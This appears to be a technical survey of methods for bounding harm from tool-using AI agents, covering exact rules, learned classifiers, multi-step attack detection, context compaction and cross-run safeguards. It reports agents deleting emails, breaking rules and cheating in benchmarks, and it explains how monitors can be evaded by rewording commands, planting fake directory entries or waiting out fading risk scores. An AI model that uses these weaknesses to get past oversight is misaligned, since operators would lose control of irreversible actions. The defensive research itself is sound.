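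The program needs the model's answer in every reachable state, which is slow for models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 took over four hours to cover 17 states in Frozen Lake, while Gemma 3n took three seconds. The answers must also be repeatable, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds. The result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, seeds and answer-reading code they used.

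Most importantly, the model uses only the current state, not what happened before. A tool-using agent normally has access to its whole transcript, and even short runs can produce far too many different transcripts to check.

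## How often per-action checks miss harm

The bounds in the previous sections assume that the gate applies its test correctly. For Baheri and Wei's gate this is a small assumption, because the gate only looks up the proposed tool in a list. Many gates now in use instead ask a language model whether an action looks dangerous. The risk of a whole run then depends on the check's miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through.

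### Exact rules

An exact rule is ordinary code, such as "block any deletion in production unless there is a confirmation on record". Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, set out what such a rule can guarantee. If the code is correct, every action passes through it, and no language model helps decide the verdict, then nothing the agent writes can make a forbidden action run. This holds for any agent and any number of steps. But the guarantee covers only the actions that the rule forbids, so an agent that is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

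Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four exact rules on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-4o mini, used booking tools that carried out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbade. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Checks enforcing the four rules read the database before each change and rejected requests that broke a rule. These checks raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

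In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agent handled all 16 runs correctly with the gates, but at most one in 16 without them. The lie had no effect on the gate, which checks only the booking record.

An exact rule can still be wrong. The baggage rule blocked 42 requests, 40 of which the correct solutions required. The cancellation rule blocked 161, none of which appear in the correct solutions. This audit covered only blocked requests, so it measured false alarms, not misses. A gate can also miss a harmful request when its code crashes, because the harness then lets the request through. That may be sensible for airline bookings, but it voids the guarantee.

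### Learned judges

Nobody can list every way a shell command might do damage, so developers also use models to judge commands. Claude Code now sends each tool call through a classifier by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier Anthropic post lists incidents that the classifier should prevent, including an attempt to run migrations on a production database, and describes auto mode as "a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails".

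Estimates of the classifier's miss rate vary widely. The blog gu-log (2026) reports results from Anthropic's own evaluation, the website Hyrax describes a later comparison with human reviewers, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test.

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | gu-log |
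| Dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Hyrax |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | gu-log |
| Risky actions in ambiguous maintenance tasks | 142 | 81% | BestHub |

The 81% comes from tasks such as cleaning up old branches, with instructions that varied in specificity. It is debatable which actions the user had authorized in these tasks, and another language model did most of the labelling. The published figures also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier because an earlier stage had already let them through, so improving the classifier would not have stopped them.

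Designers can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. The first stage of Anthropic's system, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 10,000 ordinary calls, that reduces wrongly blocked calls from 850 to 40, which helps explain why the company accepted the extra misses.

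Human testers did much worse in the comparison that Hyrax describes, stopping 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialized guardrails on more than 1,000 records of multi-step tool use. They took records of runs that had completed their tasks correctly, inserted one of 12 kinds of risk into each, and cut the record off at that point. The risks range from serious ones, such as a leaked password, to ones that would often do no harm, such as a missing type label.

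When the prompt asked only whether a record was safe, most judges strongly favored one answer. GPT-5 mini flagged 92% of the altered records but also 83% of the unaltered ones. Llama3-8B-Guard, a specialized guardrail, flagged about 14% of altered records and under 3% of unaltered ones. It caught every leak of a user's personal data but less than 4% of injected instructions. The best result came from Qwen3-14B, which missed 17% of altered records and falsely flagged 16% of unaltered ones when the prompt offered it four broad categories of risk to choose from.

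Accuracy was higher on records with 15 or more steps than on records with five. This is encouraging for long runs, though 15 steps is still short. Benchmark scores had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), but a correlation of about 0.8 with skill at reading structured data, so many misses may come from trouble reading the logs.

However accurate a learned judge is on average, it can't offer the guarantee that an exact rule can. Bhattarai and Vu argue, with only a sketch of a proof, that some text can always fool a filter that separates instructions from data by reading them, because the attacker also writes text.

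### Harm spread over several actions

In an example from *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Every step looks routine, but together they leak the file. A check based only on the current action would have to block all public links or allow this one.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the legitimate run, the payee is a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the other run, the account number appears only in an email that an attacker planted. The transfer looks the same in both, and only the earlier steps show where the account number came from.

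Exact rules can refer to earlier actions in a run. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "no irreversible action without an earlier approval" and applied them to recorded runs, without running any agents. The records came from AgentDojo and STAC, a set of 483 attacks that each lead to harm through a series of harmless-looking tool calls.

| Recorded runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|
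| STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% |

The rules' memory made no difference on AgentDojo because its users never get a turn to approve anything, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. The rules can also miss an attack when an approval is on record. One STAC attack searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion`, and then deletes. Because the approval comes before the deletion, the rule correctly raises no alarm, and the attack succeeds.

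A more specific rule made better use of memory by flagging a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging transfers in general, this cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 legitimate banking runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But memory gives attackers a new target. The researchers planted one line formatted like a directory entry, and the rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They then changed the rule to trust only replies to the agent's own lookups. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and detection didn't change. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule.

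Checks that rely on an agent's history can also miss harm when that history is incomplete. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that such checks can enforce links between calls only when the monitor observes those calls. If the agent runs a script that makes 50 requests, a gate at the level of tool calls may register only one action. Similarly, if the harness clears the check's history between runs, the check will miss an attack that spans two runs.

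In Lin and colleagues' DreamGuard, a small neural network learns what to keep in a running summary of the run. It predicts how the proposed action would change that summary and produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually accumulating risk, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Its early interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action.

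These percentages are multiples of 1/27, so the test set probably contained about 27 unsafe runs. Catching 26 of 27 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16%. On three benchmarks not used in its training, DreamGuard missed 23% to 26% of unsafe runs and had a false alarm rate of 10% to 29%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it reached a safety rate of 72.9%.

The running summary helped mainly by reducing false alarms. On one of the three benchmarks, a version without it flagged every unsafe run but also 74% of the safe ones, while the full system flagged 77% of the unsafe runs and 10% of the safe ones. The payee rule showed the same pattern. A check that uses the history can clear many actions it would otherwise treat as suspicious, so a designer can set a stricter threshold without raising too many false alarms.

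Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using the highest score from each run in a set of safe runs. This limits the share of safe runs that trigger a false alarm at any point, but it does not limit how often the checks miss harm.

*SciTrace* (2026) tested a check that examines sequences of tool calls by scientific research agents. The check caught 63 of 80 "compositional escapes" (79%), ranging from 15 of 18 in biology to 9 of 14 in information science. So even a check built to find harm spread over several actions missed about a fifth of the cases.

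### What misses do to a whole run

In the four-state example, an agent in W (write permission) does harm with probability 0.02 per step. Suppose the operator adds a check that catches nine in ten of these harmful writes and sends the agent back to R (read-only). The chance of harm from W falls to 0.002, and the chance of returning to R rises from 0.18 to 0.198. The long-run risks then satisfy

$$r(R)=0.90\,r(R)+0.05\,r(W),\qquad r(W)=0.198\,r(R)+0.80\,r(W)+0.002.$$

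The solution is $r(R)=1/101$, so the check lowers the risk of a run that starts in R from 9.1% to 1.0%.

This assumes that the agent gives up after one refusal. If it can propose the write up to four times, and each proposal has an independent 10% chance of getting past the check, the write succeeds with probability $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. The risk from R is then 3.3%. The table also gives results for two of the miss rates measured for Claude Code.

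| Miss rate | One proposal | Up to four proposals | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| 17% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 81% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With no limit on proposals, any check with independent misses is worthless against an agent that keeps trying.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If a check always gives the same verdict on the same command, the risk would stay at 1.0% however many times an agent repeated the command word for word. An agent that rewrites the command, perhaps by moving the deletion into a script, is in effect searching for a version the check misses. Its risk could be anywhere between 1.0% and 9.1%.

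An agent can't get past a correct exact rule by retrying. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts, but the forbidden change never went through. A learned judge might eventually approve a repeated request, so the operator needs to limit retries, such as by halting the run at the fourth refusal, as in Baheri and Wei's experiments.

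### How many tests a low miss rate takes

Suppose a check catches all of $n$ independent harmful actions in a test. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest rate left is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln 20}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Limiting the risk to one in a million therefore takes the three million harmless steps mentioned earlier. The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ with one failure and about $6.3/n$ with two.

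Only harmful actions can be used to measure a miss rate, and realistic ones are scarce. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real actions, the test would have shown only that it misses less than about 6% of such actions. If it had caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, the limit for commands of that kind would have been 0.3%.

An operator who knows how often the agent proposes harmful actions can run fewer tests. If the agent proposes a harmful action at most once in 1,000 steps, a miss rate of one in 1,000 keeps harm to at most one in a million per step. Establishing that miss rate takes 3,000 harmful test actions, all caught. But an attacker who plants instructions in a file can make harmful proposals far more common, which invalidates the calculation. For the same reason, a risk budget can't use the average miss rate to decide how much risk to count for each action.

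The trials also have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of one attack may be little more informative than a single attempt. And if developers fix the check after a miss and repeat the same tests, a clean result is little evidence that the check will catch attacks they haven't tried.

### Controlling the error rate during use

An operator can keep testing a system while it runs instead of finishing all testing beforehand. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a way to do this for specialist models that answer questions inside one organization. In their main example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and citations. The model changes every week, so a test from last month may no longer apply.

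Each answer comes with a confidence score, and the system releases an answer only if the model is confident enough. The method considers 15 possible cut-offs for confidence and keeps a separate account of imaginary money for each, starting at 1. Whenever an answer meets a cut-off, the verifier's verdict changes that account:

- If the answer passes, the account is multiplied by $1+\lambda\alpha$.
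- If it fails, the account is multiplied by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$.

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the method chooses before seeing the verdict. If the true error rate at a cut-off is $\alpha$ or higher, the account can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300. If the system uses only cut-offs whose accounts have reached 300, the chance of ever approving a bad cut-off among the 15 is at most 5%. The full method adds a correction for restarting the accounts when the model drifts. Such an account is called an e-process, and the operator can check it after every answer without weakening the guarantee.

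With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a pass multiplies the account by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. The account reaches 300 after 231 passes in a row, and each failure takes about 26 more passes to make up. Larger bets grow the account faster but lose more on each failure. At the largest bet allowed, the account after $n$ passes is $1/(1-\alpha)^n$, which reaches 20 after about $3/\alpha$ passes, and a single failure reduces it to zero. This is the rule of three again, so certifying an error rate of one in a million would still take millions of verdicts.

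Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, and the error rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. At the main settings, the system released about 53% of answers on average. When they arranged questions in deliberately difficult orders, the error rate again stayed within the limit, but the system released nothing in 9 of the 16 tests. This seems to conflict with the abstract's claim of "non-refusing deployment on every cell".

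The method needs a pass-or-fail verdict on every answer, including those it withholds, because a cut-off must be approved before the system uses it. A variant needs verdicts on only a fraction of the answers. The verdicts have to come from a deterministic program, and Khosravi and Huo do not cover language model judges. They also assume that the model changes only between answers and that errors become more common as confidence falls.

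A coding agent could get suitable verdicts from automated tests, at least for mistakes it can reverse. If it deletes a database, the verdict comes too late, and if the gate blocks the deletion, the operator may never find out whether it would have done harm. The limit also applies to the share of actions that go wrong, not the chance that any of them does, so a 5% limit would permit 25 bad actions in a run of 500.

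## What breaks when the agent's history matters

The four-state table gives an agent with write permission a 2% chance of doing harm at its next step, whatever happened earlier in the run. For a language model, the real chance may depend on an instruction from 300 steps ago or a mistake the agent has made since, in which case a certificate based on the four states can be wrong.

### The full history always works as a state

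Every process has the Markov property if its state is its full history, because nothing else in the past is left to change the odds. Let $M_t$ be the probability of harm given that history:

$$M_t=\Pr[\text{harm by step } T\mid h_t].$$

If a run's risk is 9% now, its possible risks after the next step must average 9%, or the current figure would be wrong. The run's risk given its history so far, $M_t$, is therefore a martingale. It is also a barrier function whose bound equals the true risk, like the exact reach probability in a small model. So a perfect certificate exists for every agent in every environment, however the agent uses its memory.

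Ville's inequality also limits how often runs get into serious danger. If the risk at the start is 1%, at most 2% of runs ever reach a risk of 50%. An operator who knew $M_t$ could stop runs at that point and would rarely need to.

$M_t$ is hard to compute, and the result is hard to verify. Long histories almost never repeat, so logs contain too few examples of any one history to estimate how often it leads to harm. A learned model can estimate the risk for a new history, but someone must still prove that the estimate never rises on average, even after unseen histories. Proofs that assume similar states lead to similar behavior don't help, since two transcripts that differ only in the word "not" may lead to opposite actions.

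### Learning the risk one token at a time

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate this kind of martingale for responses that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A small neural network uses the model's internal activations to estimate $V$, the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. A filter accepts the next token only if $V$ stays at or above a threshold $c$. Otherwise the model draws another token.

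If $V$ were exact, the filtered response would be safe with probability at least $c$ from every point it could reach. The filter would also never make responses less safe than the unfiltered model's, because it removes only tokens with a value below the threshold, which raises the average value.

A further guarantee limits needless interventions. If the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the filter would alter at most this share of its safe responses:

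$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Among responses that will end safely, the ratio $(1-V)/V$ is a martingale that starts at $(1-p)/p$, and $V$ falls below $c$ exactly when the ratio rises above $(1-c)/c$. Ville's inequality then gives the formula.

With $p=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, the filter would alter at most 11% of safe responses but guarantee only a 50% chance of safety. A 99% guarantee requires $c=0.99$. The limit on the share of safe responses altered is then below 100% only if the unfiltered model is already more than 99% safe.

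In practice $V$ is an estimate, which need not be a martingale. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold with a separate sample of safe responses. This restores the limit on needless interventions but not the minimum probability of safety. The filter also tries only a limited number of tokens and uses the highest-rated one if none passes.

In one comparison on three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76–86% to about 93%. The settings used let it alter 45%, 65% or 85% of safe responses, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B judged which responses were harmless and also produced the labels used to train the value network, so the real improvement may be smaller.

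This is an advance for text, but it would be harder to apply to an agent that uses tools. Unlike a token that no one has read yet, a tool call can't be taken back once it has run. The value network would have to predict how a database or script responds as well as what the model writes next.

### Instructions that leave the context

Operators therefore usually rely on a short abstract state, which can omit important facts, such as whether the agent can still see its instructions.

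A transcript can outgrow the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. The harness then usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the transcript, and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent continues without it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask first. According to Goldman (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. Yue, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction, "don't action until I tell you to". Her weeks of testing were evidence only about runs without compaction.

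*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this incident into an experiment. An agent using the model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under a similar instruction, and the harness compacted the transcript at 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of those sessions.

The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all.

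Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a $100 spending limit. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, the agent broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs whose summary omitted it and in none of the 18 whose summary kept it.

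Violations rose most for rules specific to one organization, by 50 percentage points. For rules that many models follow anyway, the average rise was 6 points, though it was 14 points for a ban on destructive commands in a production database. The summaries were deliberately short. When Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

More capable models on longer tasks also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents software projects with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of an agent's history omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. But the cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules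 caused it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover the requirements from its own files, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

A harness can avoid much of this loss by storing the rules separately. In Chen's tests, adding the rule back after every compaction reduced violations to zero. An exact rule in the gate is even safer because it doesn't depend on what is in the agent's context.

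### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes are also part of its history. To isolate the effect of these mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in the transcript with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy fell as the share of errors in a model's earlier answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but they still did worse after errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so this effect may be weaker in those agents.

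An agent's chance of error may depend on what happened earlier in the run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. If only the previous step mattered, the overall error rate would be 3.3%, so an operator who measured only the average would see almost no sign of this dependence. Other material in the context can also affect performance. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text disrupted a model's running count far more than its work on the current step.

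For a bound on irreversible harm, such dependence matters when recoverable errors make a later disaster more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for errors that accumulate in this way. If the error rate is $\bar q$ after a clean history and each earlier error adds $c$ to it, the rate at step $t$ is roughly

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

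With $\bar q=0.1\%$ and $c=0.01$, the error rate would reach about 14% by step 500. The paper doesn't fit these numbers to real agents and presents the formula only as a qualitative approximation.

In this model, adding the number of earlier errors to the state would restore the Markov property, but the harness would have to detect the errors to count them. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the original error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

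In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where a file was. It sent the question to the wrong person and then waited 81 turns for an answer. A list of facts about files and permissions would not have recorded the agent's false belief that it had asked the right person, even though that belief determined everything it did next.

### Memory, model updates and environments that react

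Many agents write notes for later runs. A certificate assumes a known starting state, but what an agent does in its second run may depend on what it wrote in the first. Chen and colleagues treat such long-term memory as separate from the length of a task, so a series of short runs can depend on history as much as one long run does.

Updating a model can also invalidate the certificate for a particular agent, even if the model that chooses the actions stays the same. In one of Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke organization-specific rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. An operator who replaced only the summarizing model could therefore make the agent much more likely to break such rules.

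Baheri and Wei's bound still holds when an agent forgets an instruction, repeats its errors, reads old notes or runs on a new model, as long as the environment behaves as before. The bound covers the most harmful agent that the gate admits, and none of these changes can make an agent more harmful than that.

But the bound fails if the environment reacts to the agent's earlier actions, unless the abstract state records the relevant history. In the file-system example, a human reviewer approves half of all requests for write permission, which gives a worst-case risk of 2.0% for a run that starts in R. Real reviewers may become less careful. In the comparison that Hyrax describes, human testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If the reviewer began to approve 90% of requests after seeing many harmless ones, the worst-case risk from R would rise to about 15%.

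### What a missing fact does to the bound

Suppose a user tells the four-state agent to ask before deleting anything, and compaction removes the instruction. The chance of harm from W (write permission) rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the chance of staying in W falls from 0.80 to 0.72. For a run without the instruction, the long-run risks satisfy

$$r(R)=0.90\,r(R)+0.05\,r(W),\qquad r(W)=0.18\,r(R)+0.72\,r(W)+0.10.$$

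The solution is $r(R)=5/19$, or about 26%, which is above the certificate's bound of 10%. An operator who knew the new probabilities would have caught the error with the one-step test, because the expected next score in W is now 0.262, above the limit of 0.2.

Most runs would start with the instruction and lose it later, if at all. If each step had a 1% chance of losing it permanently, the risk from R would be 12.8%, still above the certified 10%. The operator could calculate this correctly by splitting R and W into versions with and without the instruction, which gives six states instead of four. But someone has to realize beforehand that the instruction's presence matters, and know how often compaction removes it.

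Baheri and Wei calculate how much their bound has to rise if the abstract state leaves something out. Take two histories with the same abstract state and the same next action, and add up the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. Let $\eta$ be the largest such total for any pair of histories. If the Markov property holds, $\eta$ is zero. Otherwise, the bound over $T$ steps rises by at most

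$$\frac{T\eta}{2}.$$

In the example, $\eta = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16$. The allowance is therefore eight percentage points per step, or 80 points over ten steps. Over 100 steps it reaches 800 points, and the bound is useless. Keeping the allowance to one point over 100 steps would require an $\eta$ of at most 0.0002.

The formula is crude because it adds the full allowance at every step, even in R, where the instruction makes no difference. Baheri and Wei's theorem also allows a tighter calculation, which repeats the worst-case recursion with wider ranges for the probabilities. If the operator knows that only the probabilities in W can vary, and by no more than 0.16 in total, this calculation gives a risk from R of at most 33% over any number of steps. That is much closer to the true 26%, but still too high for most purposes.

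### Testing for the Markov property

Operators can search their logs for signs of missing facts. Baheri and Wei's test checks whether the next state depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. For each pair of current state and action with enough data, it compares the next states that followed different previous states.

The test found no dependence in any of the 160 pairs it could examine on Baheri and Wei's grid, or in any of the 15 in the file-system sandbox. They then removed the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation. The test found dependence in four of the seven pairs it could still examine, so it detected a real defect.

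However, a clean result can't establish the Markov property, because the test covers only situations that appear often in the logs and goes back only one state. The problem in the compaction example depends on whether the instruction is still in the context. Almost nothing about that can be inferred from whether the agent was in R or W one step earlier, so the test would probably miss the problem.

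Including more of the agent's history quickly leaves too little data. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, no pair on the grid had enough observations to test.

The test also can't detect some small effects that would still matter for a strict bound. In the sandbox, the largest difference it measured was 0.08. Shuffling the data to remove any real dependence often produced larger differences, with a 95th percentile of 0.20, so 0.08 is easily explained by chance. But if $\eta$ were 0.08, it would add 40 percentage points to the bound over ten steps. Ruling out all but a negligible $\eta$ would take millions of observations of each pair, and would still rule out only the kind of dependence the test measures.

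If a test reveals a missing fact, the operator can add it to the state. Baheri and Wei recommend certifying the new version with separate logs, because their guarantee doesn't cover a state that someone chose by looking at the same data.

### Checks that start afresh with every run

Some agents work in an unattended loop, finding new tasks and handling each in a separate run. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia et al., 2026) points out that common safeguards keep no record of anything suspicious after a run ends, while the agent's memory carries over to the next run.

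Their main theorem starts from the fact that a check can react only to what it observes. If its observations over a whole series of runs have the same probabilities whether the series is harmful or harmless, its alarms do too. A check that catches 99% of harmful series would then also raise an alarm in 99% of harmless ones. Neither a more powerful model nor a longer memory of the same observations can improve on this. The check needs different evidence, such as a reliable record of where a request came from or who authorized it.

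The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and Wu and colleagues note that resetting a check doesn't by itself make harmful and harmless runs look alike. It is still a useful warning against trying to fix missing information with a better classifier. The problem is much the same when harmful and harmless runs look nearly alike, because a check's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate only by as much as the observations differ.

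A check can also observe evidence in one run and lose it before the next. One remedy is to carry a risk score forward and let it fade. Suppose the score starts at 0.8 and shrinks by 30% with each uneventful run, and the gate blocks certain actions while the score is at least 0.5. After two uneventful runs the score is 0.39, and the gate permits them again. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the loop, so a fading score only postpones the risk.

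Wu and colleagues tested these settings. The fading score prevented every violation after one uneventful run, but 97% of attacks succeeded after two. When the score stopped fading once a rule-based alarm went off, it prevented all of these attacks. But this makes false alarms permanent. In a separate test where nobody could clear the alarm, no agent completed its full set of tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an authorized person should clear an alarm for a specific purpose, instead of letting it expire.

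Their system, LoopHarness, keeps such records across runs. They prove a limit on the number of unauthorized irreversible actions under these assumptions:

- Every irreversible action passes through one gate, which allows at most $m$ of them per run.
- The gate counts actions that break an explicit authorization rule or come with evidence of an attack. The loop stops when the count reaches $B$, and no restart can lower the count.
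- If a run contains an unauthorized action that the rules don't recognize, a separate checker detects it with probability at least $q$, whatever happened before, and stops the loop.

The expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is then at most

$$B+m-1+\frac{m}{q},$$

however many runs the loop contains. The first part, $B+m-1$, covers actions that break an explicit rule. The loop stops once there are $B$ of them, though a few more may go through before the gate next checks the count. This part uses no language model, so it holds even if the checker is compromised. The second part covers actions the rules miss. On average, at most $1/q$ runs can contain such an action before the checker stops the loop, and each run contains at most $m$.

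With $B=5$ and $m=3$, the limit is 13 actions if $q=0.5$ and 67 if $q=0.05$. It is hard to justify a value for $q$ because the checker must achieve it after every possible history, which a good average on a benchmark doesn't establish. If harmful and harmless runs look alike to the checker, it can reach a given $q$ only by stopping harmless runs at least as often.

The bound is useful where an organization can tolerate a few bad actions, such as small payments made in error. It can't show that a production database will probably survive, because even with the best possible values, $B=m=q=1$, the limit is two actions, which still allows a single disaster.

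In the main experiment, attacks succeeded in 97.6% of 1,000 series of runs with ordinary per-run safeguards and in 0.1% with LoopHarness. With LoopHarness, the agent still completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks. Each attack broke a rule that one component of LoopHarness explicitly checks, so the result mainly confirms that the components work as designed.

A separate experiment ran on tasks that were not used to tune the system. With per-run safeguards, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-run series and 6.2% of ten-run series. The rate was still 6.2% for twenty-run series, although a constant risk per run would have raised it to about 11%. With LoopHarness, none of the 485 attacks at each length succeeded.

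## Bounding harm when the environment's model is unknown

Baheri and Wei's method estimates the environment's responses from logs, but only for situations that a short list of facts can describe. An agent with a real shell will meet situations that no such list can describe. Researchers have tried two theoretical approaches to bounding harm in those situations without knowing the transition probabilities. The basic results of both approaches also don't assume the Markov property, so the environment's response may depend on the entire history. One approach uses a weighted list of theories about the world, and the other uses a mentor whom the agent can ask for help.

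### Blocking an action if a plausible theory predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the gate a list of theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible next observation after any history, and a probability of harm to every proposed action. The theories start with prior weights that add up to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights.

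For example, suppose an agent wants to run a cleanup script for the hundredth time, and the gate considers three theories about it.

| Theory | Prior weight | Weight after 99 harmless runs | Predicted risk on run 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script only clears temporary files | 90% | 97.6% | 0 |
| Each run has a 2% chance of deleting production data | 9% | 1.3% | 2% |
| The hundredth run deletes production data | 1% | 1.1% | 100% |

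The weighted average of the predicted risks is 1.1%, so a gate that blocks actions above 5% would let the script run, and the data would be lost if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following the most worried member is always safe, but it gives a veto to members whose theories fit the evidence badly. The gate should therefore follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

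If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the gate can multiply each theory's weight by the risk it predicts, then use the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other. Another theory can then have a higher product only if it predicts a higher risk, so the gate never underestimates the true risk from that point on. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

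### Dependent data and the role of the prior

An agent's observations aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never outweigh all the others, but it is unlikely to lose nearly all its weight. Let $w_t$ be its weight after $t$ observations. By Bayes' rule, a new observation $z$ changes the inverse of this weight to

$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{w_t}\cdot\frac{m(z)}{p(z)},$$

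where $p(z)$ is the probability that the true theory gave to $z$, and $m(z)$ is the weighted average over all the theories. To find the expected value, multiply by $p(z)$ and add up over all possible observations. The $p(z)$ cancels, and the $m(z)$ add up to at most 1. So $1/w_t$ is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\,w_t < c\,w_0 \text{ for some } t\,]\;\le\;c .$$

With $c=5\%$, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of always keeping a twentieth of its prior weight, however long the run. (Bengio and colleagues write $\delta$ for $c$.)

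The gate ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $c\,w_0$, the true theory stays in this set throughout the run with probability at least $1-c$. If it does, the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts for an action is at least that action's true risk at every step. In the script example, a prior weight of 1% and $c=5\%$ require an $\alpha$ below 0.0005. The third theory easily qualifies for the set, so the gate blocks the hundredth run.

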